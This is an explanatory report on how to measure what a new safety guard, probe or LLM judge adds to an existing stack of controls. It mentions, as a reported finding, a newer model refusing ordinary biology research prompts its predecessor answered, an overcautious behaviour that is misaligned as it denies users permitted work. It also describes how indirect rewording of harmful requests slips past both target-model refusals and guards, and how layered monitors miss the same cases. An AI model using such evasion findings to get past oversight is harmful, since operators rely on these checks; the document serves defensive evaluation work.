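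The two parts of this 10% are shares of different groups, the first a net 45 people and the second a net 800, so their sum is not the share of all people who were better classified. With only two categories, flagged and not flagged, the first part of the NRI is the gain in recall and the second is the fall in the false positive rate. Adding the guard to the invented stack gives +0.060 for the harmful requests and −0.009 for the harmless ones, so the NRI is +0.051. The service blocks 9,000 more harmless requests to stop 60 more harmful ones, yet the result looks like a clear improvement. Margaret Pepe, a biostatistician and critic of the measure, has argued for reporting the two parts separately.

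A continuous version of the NRI drops the categories and counts any rise or fall in predicted risk, however slight. The other 2008 measure, the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI), takes the size of the changes into account. It is the change in the average predicted probability among cases minus the change among non-cases:

IDI = (mean p, new − mean p, old among cases) − (mean p, new − mean p, old among non-cases)

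Both measures can improve when a useless predictor is added. Suppose a filter sorts requests into two equally large groups, A and B, of which 60% and 40% are harmful, and correctly gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A developer adds a useless signal and fits the new model carelessly, so that it outputs 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The average prediction rises from 0.52 to 0.60 among harmful requests and falls from 0.48 to 0.40 among harmless ones. The IDI is therefore 0.16 and the continuous NRI is 0.40, although the only change is that the model has become overconfident. Its AUROC is unchanged because the order of the requests is the same. The Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, gets worse, rising from 0.24 to 0.40.

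Defenders of the measures attribute the problem to the models. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, summarise a reply by Maarten Leening and colleagues, who say that standard fitting makes a model's predictions correct on average, so the critics' example of a badly calibrated model does not apply. Cook reports that they also suggest recalibrating the models before comparing them in a new population. Recalibration would solve the problem in the example, since it would turn 1 and 0 back into 0.6 and 0.4. But being correct on average is not enough, because the overconfident model's average prediction is 0.5, which equals the share of requests that are harmful, and both measures still give misleading results.

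The usual formulas for margins of error are also unreliable, because they assume a normal distribution, which fails for weak predictors. In simulations, Enserro and Miller compared intervals from these formulas with bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by redrawing the dataset at random, with replacement, 2,000 times and recalculating the measure each time. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the normal-theory intervals did so less than 94% of the time in two-thirds of the settings. The percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the recalculated values, mostly erred by containing the true value too often rather than too rarely, and its intervals were not unusually wide. They recommend it for general use, although it did badly for the IDI when the predictor was useless and half the cases had the outcome. They have not yet tested this advice on real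 data. Even with more accurate intervals, the measure can still favour the wrong model when a model is overconfident.

### Which measures to report

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be proper, meaning that no incorrect model is expected to score better than the correct probabilities. It should also either describe purely statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of different errors. Seventeen measures met both requirements, fourteen met one, and F1, which is popular in machine learning, met neither.

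F1 combines recall with positive predictive value:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula leaves out true negatives, so harmless requests that the control correctly leaves alone don't affect the score. Swapping the labels "harmful" and "harmless" changes the score. A missed attack and a wrongly blocked customer also have equal weight, even if one harms the operator more.

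F1 is an unstable measure of the increment because it depends on the proportion of requests that are harmful. In the invented service, adding the guard raises the stack's F1 from about 0.95 to 0.97 on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. On a day of real traffic, adding the same guard lowers F1 from 0.46 to 0.15, because the far larger number of harmless requests produces far more false positives. The operator can't determine from either change whether to add the guard.

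Van Calster and colleagues show the danger of improper measures using a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. When they corrected the model's probabilities, which had been too low, all the strictly proper measures improved, but most of the improper summaries of classification, which include F1 and plain accuracy, got noticeably worse. They also call the NRI invalid because it is improper. They recommend a core set of the AUROC, a plot of predicted against observed risk, a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome, and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, which weighs false positives by their harm. Recall and the false positive rate may be added as descriptive measures.

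Part of this advice does not apply to guards that return only "safe" or "unsafe", because they provide no probabilities to check. If a control returns a probability, the Brier score and the likelihood are good choices for comparing models with and without that control, because both are strictly proper.

The AUROC should not decide such a comparison alone. *Is the new model better?* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compares two models that predict ovarian failure in survivors of childhood cancer. Of the 875 survivors, 50 had ovarian failure. The first model used the radiation dose prescribed to the abdomen and pelvis, and the second used a costlier estimate of the dose that reached the ovaries. The second model had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.94 against 0.96, but its average precision, which summarises positive predictive value over all thresholds, was 0.68 against 0.46. The second model placed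 37 women in the highest risk group, and 30 of them had ovarian failure. The first placed 13 there, of whom 6 had it.

Zhou and colleagues explain that the AUROC gives equal weight to improvements anywhere in the range of risk, while average precision emphasises the high end, especially when the outcome is rare. They prefer average precision for finding a small high-risk group. Van Calster and colleagues reject it because it ignores true negatives and depends on how common the outcome is. In this example the Brier score, rescaled so that higher is better, agreed with average precision (0.50 against 0.23). Similarly, if a guard blocks only the highest-scoring 1% of requests, better ranking among the other 99% can raise its AUROC without changing which requests it blocks.

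### Fitting and testing on the same data

Adding a predictor to a model almost always improves its fit to the data it was built on, even if the predictor is random noise. Statisticians call this optimism, and it also affects rules that flag a case if either of two scores is high. *Test for Incremental Value of New Biomarkers Based on OR Rules* (Wang, Huang and Luedtke, 2018) examines such a rule for pancreatic cancer. The standard blood marker, CA19-9, is not elevated in about a quarter of these cancers, and researchers hope a second marker will catch some of those.

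They define the increment as the best weighted average of sensitivity and specificity that the two markers can reach together, minus the best that the old marker can reach alone. On the data used to choose the thresholds, the estimate can never be negative, because the search can always set the new marker's threshold so high that it never fires. A useless marker therefore appears to help on average.

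The usual remedy is cross-validation. The researcher divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. That removes most of the optimism, but many researchers then analyse the ten results as if they were independent, for example with an ordinary t-test. The results are not independent, because the training sets overlap heavily. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies from leading journals that had used cross-validation to test differences between models, and found that 204 had ignored the overlap.

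In simulations by Zeng and colleagues with equally good models, the two most common tests gave false positives about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times, as textbooks often advise for stability, raised the rate to 77%. DeLong's test, which was too strict on the fitting data, was too lenient here, and the corresponding rates were 21% and 77% on one dataset. Zeng and colleagues propose a modified procedure that makes pairs of results independent. An operator with plenty of labelled traffic can more simply choose all thresholds and weights on one period's requests and measure the increment once on a later period.

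### A noisily measured baseline

Fresh test data does not help if the evaluator has measured the existing control badly. A PLOS blog post uses the example of ice cream sales, which rise and fall with drownings because hot weather increases both. Ice cream sales should add nothing to a prediction of drownings that already accounts for temperature. But if the thermometer is unreliable, they will improve the prediction, because they carry information about the true temperature that the reading lacks.

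Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that this error could account for a large share of published claims of incremental validity. In their simulations, the rate of false claims approached 100% in some cases and was highest with large samples and moderately reliable measurements. Large samples make the problem worse because the leftover association is real, though small, and a test with enough data will detect it.

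The same thing can happen with a target model's refusals, which vary from one attempt to the next. If an evaluator records only one answer per request, a new guard may predict harm even after accounting for whether the model refused. The guard may have detected something the model cannot, or it may just be a second noisy reading of the same property. Either way, the extra catches are real for an operator whose deployed model also answers only once. But asking the existing model several times and combining its verdicts might produce the same gain without a guard.

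The guard's measured increment is false if it comes from noise that exists only in the evaluation. For example, a log might record a filter's verdict as "high" or "low" when the live filter acts on a precise score. The guard's increment then includes information the stack already uses. To check for this, the evaluator can rerun the existing controls on the test cases, keep their full scores, and see whether the increment shrinks.

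### The same false-alarm budget

In the invented service, adding the guard to the stack yields 60 more catches but also raises false alarms from 1,998 to 10,998 a day. Some of the gain might therefore come from allowing more false alarms.

A fair test compares the stack with and without the guard at the same number of false alarms. Suppose the operator lowers the old filter's threshold until the existing stack also blocks 10,998 harmless requests, and the stack then stops 945 harmful ones. At that number of false alarms, the guard adds 15 catches, not 60. The operator could have caught the other 45 without the guard by lowering the threshold.

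Ganguly and Huang (2025), in *Sequential Testing for Assessing the Incremental Value of Biomarkers*, build this principle into a formal test for new cancer markers. They fix a false positive rate t and compare the sensitivity of the old and new marker panels at that rate:

increment = sensitivity with the new marker at t − sensitivity without it at t

Their null hypothesis is that the increment is no larger than a minimum worthwhile gain, chosen in advance, so a marker has to add more than that minimum, not just more than zero. An operator could likewise require at least 20 extra catches a day within the budget, and the guard with 15 would fail.

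Some stacks can't be adjusted to allow more false alarms, because pattern rules and a model's refusals often have no threshold to change. The evaluator can at least calculate how many harmful requests random blocking would stop with the same number of extra false alarms. If a guard blocks 9,000 of the 997,002 harmless requests that the stack lets through, that is about 0.9%, and randomly blocking the same share of the 100 missed harmful requests would stop about one. A guard that stops 60 is clearly doing more than just flagging more requests. A prompted general model tuned to produce the same number of false alarms would be a harder comparator to beat.

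The false positive budget needs a justification. Van Calster and colleagues object to setting a minimum acceptable sensitivity or specificity merely because the number sounds reasonable, since the right level depends on how common the harm is and how serious each kind of error is. A guard can look valuable at a 1% false positive rate and worthless at 0.1%, so an evaluator who does not yet know the operator's limit should report the increment at several budgets.

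## Counting only the harm the model would have done

A guard can stay within its false-alarm limit and still prevent almost no harm if the target model would have refused the flagged requests anyway. Zhang and colleagues put the same guard, Llama Guard 3, in front of two target models and sent each model 100 harmful requests in plain text. The guard blocked 81 of the 100 each time. It reduced Pixtral's harmful answers from 45 to 9. InternVL3 gave 5 harmful answers with or without the guard, because it already refused nearly everything the guard blocked.

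Some evaluators choose target models that refuse few harmful requests. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a jailbreak defence on three models with "relatively weak internal safety protection", including Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, so that the defence's effect would be clearer. This is a sensible way to study detection, but a company whose model refuses more should expect a smaller reduction in harm.

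### One request in three wordings

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how well controls catch the requests a model would answer. The study used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three versions: an indirect one that implies the aim, a direct one that states it plainly, and a blunt one that spells it out. One version was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Only 14 originals were indirect, so the model wrote nearly all the indirect versions. Two LLM judges checked that the versions asked for the same thing. Two people who reviewed 100 of the sets agreed in 97% and 100% of cases, although they often could not tell the direct version from the blunt one.

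Karne sent every version eight times to the target model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, and an LLM judge labelled each response as complying, refusing or deflecting. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in at least one softer form. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful as a response to the original request.

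The study tested seven controls on the same requests. Four were guards that read only the text, and two were probes on Gemma's activations. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares the activations for a request with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each control's threshold so that the control flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each control kept the same threshold for all three wordings.

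### Recall on answered and refused requests

The first three columns of figures below are for the indirect wording. The last column shows how many of the 344 newly answered requests each control missed.

| Control | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 245 |
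| WildGuard | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 261 |

Every control did worse on the harmful requests the model answered. The AUROC doesn't show this because it measures how well a control separates all 647 harmful requests from the harmless ones, including harmful requests the model would have refused. The linear probe has a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard, but it catches 21% of the harmful requests the model answered, while gpt-oss-safeguard catches 55%.

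The gap for gpt-oss-safeguard was larger with the direct wording, where its recall was 0.78 on refused requests and 0.39 on answered ones. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts also changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

Perhaps Gemma answers the less serious requests, and the guards rightly score those lower. Karne checked this by dividing the requests into eight categories of harm. Recall pooled over the four guards was higher on refused requests in every category, though requests within a category can still differ in severity. Severity is a less likely explanation for the effect of rewording, because the blunt and indirect versions are of the same request. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 76% and 59%.

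Both the target model and the guards seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne calculated how Qwen3Guard's activations change, on average, when a request is reworded from indirect to blunt, then added that change to the activations while the guard processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share of requests flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text was the same. A random change of equal size had no effect, while one calculated entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. This suggests that the guard responds strongly to style, but Karne tested only one guard this way and does not regard the result as proof.

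A looser threshold helps some guards much more than others. At a false positive rate of 10%, WildGuard missed only 39 of the 344 requests, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. Few operators could accept blocking one harmless request in ten.

### Combining controls within one budget

Blocking whatever either WildGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard flagged caught only slightly more requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone when both setups flagged the same share of harmless prompts. With each control at its own 1% threshold, the pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and when Karne let gpt-oss-safeguard flag that many, it missed 116 on its own.

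When Karne held every combination to 1% false positives, no pair that blocked a request if either control flagged it beat the best single control. The best pair missed 163 requests (95% interval 145 to 180), so it may have been about as good as gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven controls together missed 184, because each needed a stricter threshold to keep total false positives within the 1% limit, and the controls tended to miss the same requests. Averaging the scores of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard reduced the misses to 133, but none of the other 20 pairs beat the best single control when their scores were averaged.

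### Retraining a guard on several wordings

Karne also tried to correct the weakness by retraining Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests, then tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 in their indirect form. The table shows results for different training sets, with the threshold reset each time to flag 1% of the WildChat prompts. "Alarming words" refers to harmless requests that contain a word associated with harm.

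| Training data | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.24 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.44 |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 0.42 | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.46 |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 0.98 | 16.1% | 11.2% | 0.64 |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 0.89 | 1.1% | 9.4% | 0.55 |
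| As above, plus alarming words and a penalty | 0.88 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 0.52 |

When only the harmful training requests included indirect versions, the retrained guard flagged 16.1% of harmless indirect requests. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings mostly fixed this and kept recall at 0.89, but false alarms on harmless requests with alarming words still rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Karne roughly halved that increase by adding such requests to the training data and penalising changes to the guard's verdicts on harmless text. Adding harmless requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that models wrongly refuse, erased the whole gain on the 24 other test sets.

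Karne's results at other thresholds show that the improvement does not come only from flagging more requests. At a stricter threshold, the last guard in the table flagged none of the harmless requests with alarming words and still caught 60% of the harmful requests the model answered, against 24% for the original guard. But its recall on the other test sets was then only 0.21, against the original guard's 0.44. The 0.89 may also be too high, because the training and test requests came from the same benchmarks and rewriting process. A deployer would need to retrain and test the guard on wordings from its own traffic.

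### Results on other target models

The main results come from one target model and single English requests without a system prompt, so they may not apply to long conversations or agents. Karne repeated the guard tests with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. Llama Guard 3's recall was 3.4 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones, but gpt-oss-safeguard's recall was about the same on both.

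*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares separate guards with the refusals of 15 open models. On a set of 2,248 reworded prompts, the median model refused 32% of the harmful ones and 4.5% of the harmless ones. When set to flag harmless prompts as often as each model refused them, the published version of Latent Guard caught only 23% of the harmful prompts, about the same as a word-count classifier. Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5%, so a separate guard can outperform a model's refusals.

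However, that comparison treats the control as a replacement, so it does not show how much a control would add to those already in place. Latent Guard's recall rose to 44% when the researchers took its reading just before the model replied, but that score closely followed whether the model refused. Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and 18% of those the model answered.

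### Running the evaluation

To measure recall on answered requests for any deployment, an evaluator can first send harmful requests to the target model with the existing controls on and the new one off. Each request needs several attempts, because the model may refuse it once and answer it another time. If a model answers a request 10% of the time, a single attempt will usually be refused, but eight attempts have a 57% chance of producing at least one answer.

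If a service's attackers can keep trying, it makes sense to count a request as answered when any of eight attempts succeeds. If most users ask only once, the evaluator should instead weight each request by how often the model answers it harmfully. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to one request in all eight attempts and to another in only one. A guard that catches only the first request has a recall of 50% on answered requests, but it would stop eight of the nine harmful answers.

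The next step is to judge the full answers. Searching for refusal phrases takes less work but is unreliable. In Mishra and colleagues' study, a check of 135 replies that a phrase search had counted as answers to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial, sanitised or differently worded refusals. LLM judges sometimes decline to grade a response. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, most of these abstentions occurred where an attack had succeeded, so counting them as safe would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points. People should therefore grade the responses that the judge declines, along with a sample of the rest. In Karne's study, such a check showed that the judge had labelled some compliant answers as deflections.

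The evaluator then sets the new control's threshold on harmless traffic and calculates conditional recall on the requests that produced harmful answers. The same rule applies to false alarms, because flagging a harmless request that the existing stack would have refused anyway does not block an additional customer.

This design needs a large pool of requests, because a well-trained model answers few of them. Gemma answered 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording. At that rate, an evaluator who wanted 300 answered requests would need a pool of about 3,200.

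### Overlapping catches as insurance

Defenders of guards can reply that blocking requests the target model would refuse anyway is a useful backup. If an update weakens the model's refusals, a guard that seemed redundant will start to prevent harm.

Updating or fine-tuning a model can change what it refuses. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts to four models and their successors. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less and gave more harmful answers, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models gave fewer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), even fine-tuning on a harmless, ordinary instruction dataset substantially increased harmful answers.

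Updates can also make refusals stricter. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 of 141 biology research prompts that its predecessor had answered, and answered none that its predecessor had refused. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour was more stable within model families than between them, so an operator who switches to another developer's model may need the insurance more than one who upgrades.

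How much a guard would help depends on which refusals fail. If a model began answering blunt requests, the four guards in Karne's study would catch 76% to 99% of them. They would help less if the model became only somewhat more willing to answer indirect requests. Comparing Qwen3-32B with Gemma gives a rough idea of how much less, although they are different models rather than two versions of one. Qwen refused 470 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them in a softer wording, 126 more than Gemma did. Llama Guard 3 missed 101 more for Qwen than for Gemma, and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 42 more, so the guards caught between a fifth and two-thirds of the difference.

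Probes are a less dependable backup, because an update can change the activations they read. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that standard probes on a small Qwen model lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points after refusal fine-tuning. Retraining the probe may solve this. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful examples until the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97. An operator can check whether an old probe still works by following the procedure in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), which keeps the probe fixed, updates the model and then tests the probe again.

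The guard's value as insurance also depends on how long a failure lasts. In the invented service, the guard and the existing stack both flag the same 890 harmful requests a day. Suppose the target model's refusals are the only existing control that catches 700 of these, and an update disables them without affecting the guard. The guard would then stop 700 additional harmful requests a day. Over 30 days, if nobody noticed the failure, it would stop 21,000, about as many as its usual 60 a day would total in a year. If the operator tested refusals after every update and reversed a bad one within a day, the total would be 700. The guard would also raise 9,000 extra false alarms every day, unless the operator let it block requests only when the refusal test failed.

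## When layers miss the same cases

In the invented service, the existing stack misses 10% of harmful requests and the new guard misses 5%. The guard's conditional recall is only 60%, meaning it misses 40% of the requests that get past the stack, so 40 of every 1,000 harmful requests get past both. Multiplying the two miss rates would give 0.5%, or 5 in every 1,000, but this is right only if the guard does equally well on the requests the stack catches and those it misses.

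In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten hypothetical safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures differ from those of the others, even if it fails more often.

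### The joint miss rate

Let A equal 1 when the stack misses a harmful request and 0 when it catches it, and let B record the same for the guard. The average of A is the stack's miss rate, p₁, and the average of B is the guard's miss rate, p₂. The average of A × B is the share of harmful requests that both miss. The correlation between two yes-or-no variables like these is the phi coefficient:

φ = (P(both miss) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

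The top line is the covariance, which is the share of requests that both miss beyond what independence predicts. The bottom line is the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, φ is (0.040 − 0.005) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.535. The guard misses only 50 requests, so the two controls can share at most 50 misses, which limits φ to about 0.69. φ can reach 1 only if the controls have equal miss rates.

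The result is sensitive to φ, as the same two miss rates show.

| φ | Harmful requests missed by both | Extra catches from adding the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 21 | 79 |
| 0.535 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.69 | 50 | 50 |

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they know the accuracy of two tests only from separate studies. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that positive dependence lowers the second test's sensitivity among patients who tested negative on the first. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) recommend trying a range of plausible correlations. They illustrate this with a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers, so if misses were independent, two tests would find 99%. The second test missed the same cancer as the first,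 so the combined sensitivity stayed at 90%. With only ten cancers this could easily be chance, since even a true combined sensitivity of 99% would produce at least one miss in about one in ten samples of this size.

Correlation helps with false alarms, because layers that flag the same harmless requests block fewer of them in total. The stack and the guard both wrongly flag 990 of the same requests each day, whereas independence predicts about 20. If their false alarms were independent, the service would block 11,968 harmless requests a day instead of 10,998. An operator who assumes independence therefore overestimates both the extra catches and the extra false alarms from adding the guard.

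### Why separately built controls fail together

Two controls can miss the same cases even if they share no specific weakness, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful requests are so obvious that both controls catch them, and each control independently misses a random half of the other 100. Each control then misses 50 requests, or 5%. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.5 expected joint misses, but the actual number is about 25, because all the misses fall among the 100 hard requests. Controls can also share a specific weakness, such as the reliance on blunt wording that Karne found in guards and their target model.

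Software engineers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s, when some safety-critical systems already ran two separately written programs and compared their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

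The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, including two cases where eight programs failed at once. The difference between 126 and 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue at a computer's limited precision. But Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs with quite different mistakes also failed together, because the mistakes affected the same difficult inputs. Critics had argued that a more disciplined development process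 would have prevented the problem. Knight and Leveson pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs, written under a process much closer to the one the critics recommended, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The extra programs in the experiment helped a great deal, but less than they would have if their failures had been independent. When three of the programs voted, the majority failed on about 40 cases in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. With independent failures, the majority would have failed on about one.

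People most want to multiply the miss rates of separate controls when failures have to be extremely rare, which is also when it is hardest to check that the controls fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in such cases. For example, two controls that each miss one harmful request in 10,000 would both miss only one in 100 million if their failures were independent, and no evaluator has a test set large enough to confirm that rate.

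### Pattern rules and LLM judges

Controls on AI agents offer a good test because they can work in very different ways. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied five controls that check each action an agent proposes, such as a system command, before it runs. The test set contained 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One control was a set of 174 pattern rules that search the text of the action. The other four were LLM judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

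Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did (29 of 560). The rules missed more than either judge, at 13.4%. Yet only 1.3% of the actions (7 of 560) got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Because this rate is based on only seven cases, its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

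Yang summarises such results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the observed joint miss rate:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The two judges together count as ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers, while the rules and one judge together count as about 2.1 layers.

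The count has a floor, because a stack can't miss more than its most accurate layer does:

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln g

The floor is 1 when all layers have equal miss rates and rises as the rates diverge. In the invented service, the stack and the guard count as 1.22 layers, which could be misread as 22% of an extra layer without the floor of 1.13. The two overlap nearly as much as possible, since together they miss 40 requests and the guard alone misses 50. But the count measures only overlap and is a poor guide to whether a control is worth adding. For an operator who already has the stack, the guard still reduces the misses from 100 to 40.

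The controls in the study could also return "review", which sends the action to a human. In the figures so far, review counts as a catch. Yang also reports each result under a strict definition that counts review as a miss. Under that definition, pairs of judges counted as 1.22 to 1.44 layers, with floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rules paired with any one judge counted as 1.86 to 2.09 layers, with floors of 1.01 to 1.09. A fifth judge, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, overlapped with the others about as much as they overlapped with each other, so using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared misses.

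### What each layer added

Yang also measured increments directly by adding a control to a stack of three judges and counting the harmful actions that only the new control caught. The counts below are totals over all four ways of choosing three judges from four, under the strict definition.

| Control added to three judges | Miss rate alone | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| 174 pattern rules | 13.9% | 86 |
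| The same rules plus a pack for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules' 86 catches include repeats, because an action missed by several combinations counts once for each. On average, the rules added 21.5 catches to a stack and a fourth judge added 5.5, although the rules and the judge had nearly the same accuracy alone.

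The cloud pack reduced the rules' own misses by a fifth but added nothing to any stack. Nearly all the harmful actions it newly caught were ones all four judges already caught. A vendor that tested only the rules would report a clear improvement, but a customer already running three judges would get no benefit. This result comes from one pack with fewer than 20 new catches, so it does not mean that better rules never help.

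The short list of 50 patterns worked differently from the judges but added only 9 catches. To add many, a control also has to be reasonably good at detecting the harm.

### Limits of the result

The rules did well partly because the developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and had added rules after seeing misses on another. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of those two. On the third collection, which covers cloud accounts, software supply chains and other subjects the rules were not written for, they missed 52.9% (46 of 87). An operator whose agents do work that the rules were not written for should expect a miss rate closer to 52.9%. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the judges miss, even if its misses are fully independent of theirs.

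Yang detected no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses but did not establish that they were independent. The odds ratio is 1 when two controls' misses are unrelated, and the planned test required it to lie between 0.5 and 2 with reasonable certainty. None of the four rules-and-judge pairs passed. For one pair, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, which is consistent with anything from a negative association to a strong positive one.

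The separation was also weaker on code snippets that another research team had collected, where every control missed most of the harmful cases. On a scale from 0 (the floor) to 1 (independence), the rules paired with a judge scored only 0.43 to 0.49, though this was still higher than the 0.11 to 0.19 for pairs of judges. No attacker adapted to the controls in any of these tests, and someone who knew the rules could write actions that avoid them.

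Repeating the main test with fixed model versions for the three Anthropic judges was more encouraging, because the rules still overlapped much less with the judges than the judges did with each other. The miss rates did change substantially, with one judge missing 21 harmful actions where a newer version had missed 95. Yang recommends recording which model version answers each call, because the provider used a different version from the one requested for 50 of one judge's 112 batches.

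### Counting actions sent to a human

One judge returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other three each returned it for 2 to 17. Counting "review" as a catch changed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in that judge's favour.

| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its φ with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
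| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions it adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Layers it forms with one other judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, though the last two are better described as shrinking gains. The first is the most serious for a buyer, because the judge goes from by far the most accurate to ordinary.

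Neither definition is always right. If nobody reads the escalated actions, escalating one prevents nothing unless the system holds it until someone approves it. If reviewers do read them, the benefit depends on how many harmful actions they stop, and Yang had no data on that. An evaluator can avoid choosing between the definitions by reporting blocked, escalated and allowed actions separately, so that a deployer can apply its own reviewers' success rate. Of the judge's 21 extra catches, 8 were escalations, and reviewers who stop 80% of the harmful actions they see would stop about 6 of those.

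### Three quantities that attackers separate

The formula for joint misses assumes that both controls evaluate the same input. An experiment with attackers may violate this assumption, because an attacker who fails against one control will try something different against the next. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish three quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures |
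|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability by behaviour | Whether an attacker who targets each control separately can obtain the same kinds of harm past both |
| Shared failure on one input | Whether both controls miss the same request |
| Residual of the assembled system | How much harm an attacker obtains when targeting the whole stack |

None of these can be calculated from the others. For example, two controls may each miss some requests for the same harmful instructions but catch the ones the other misses.

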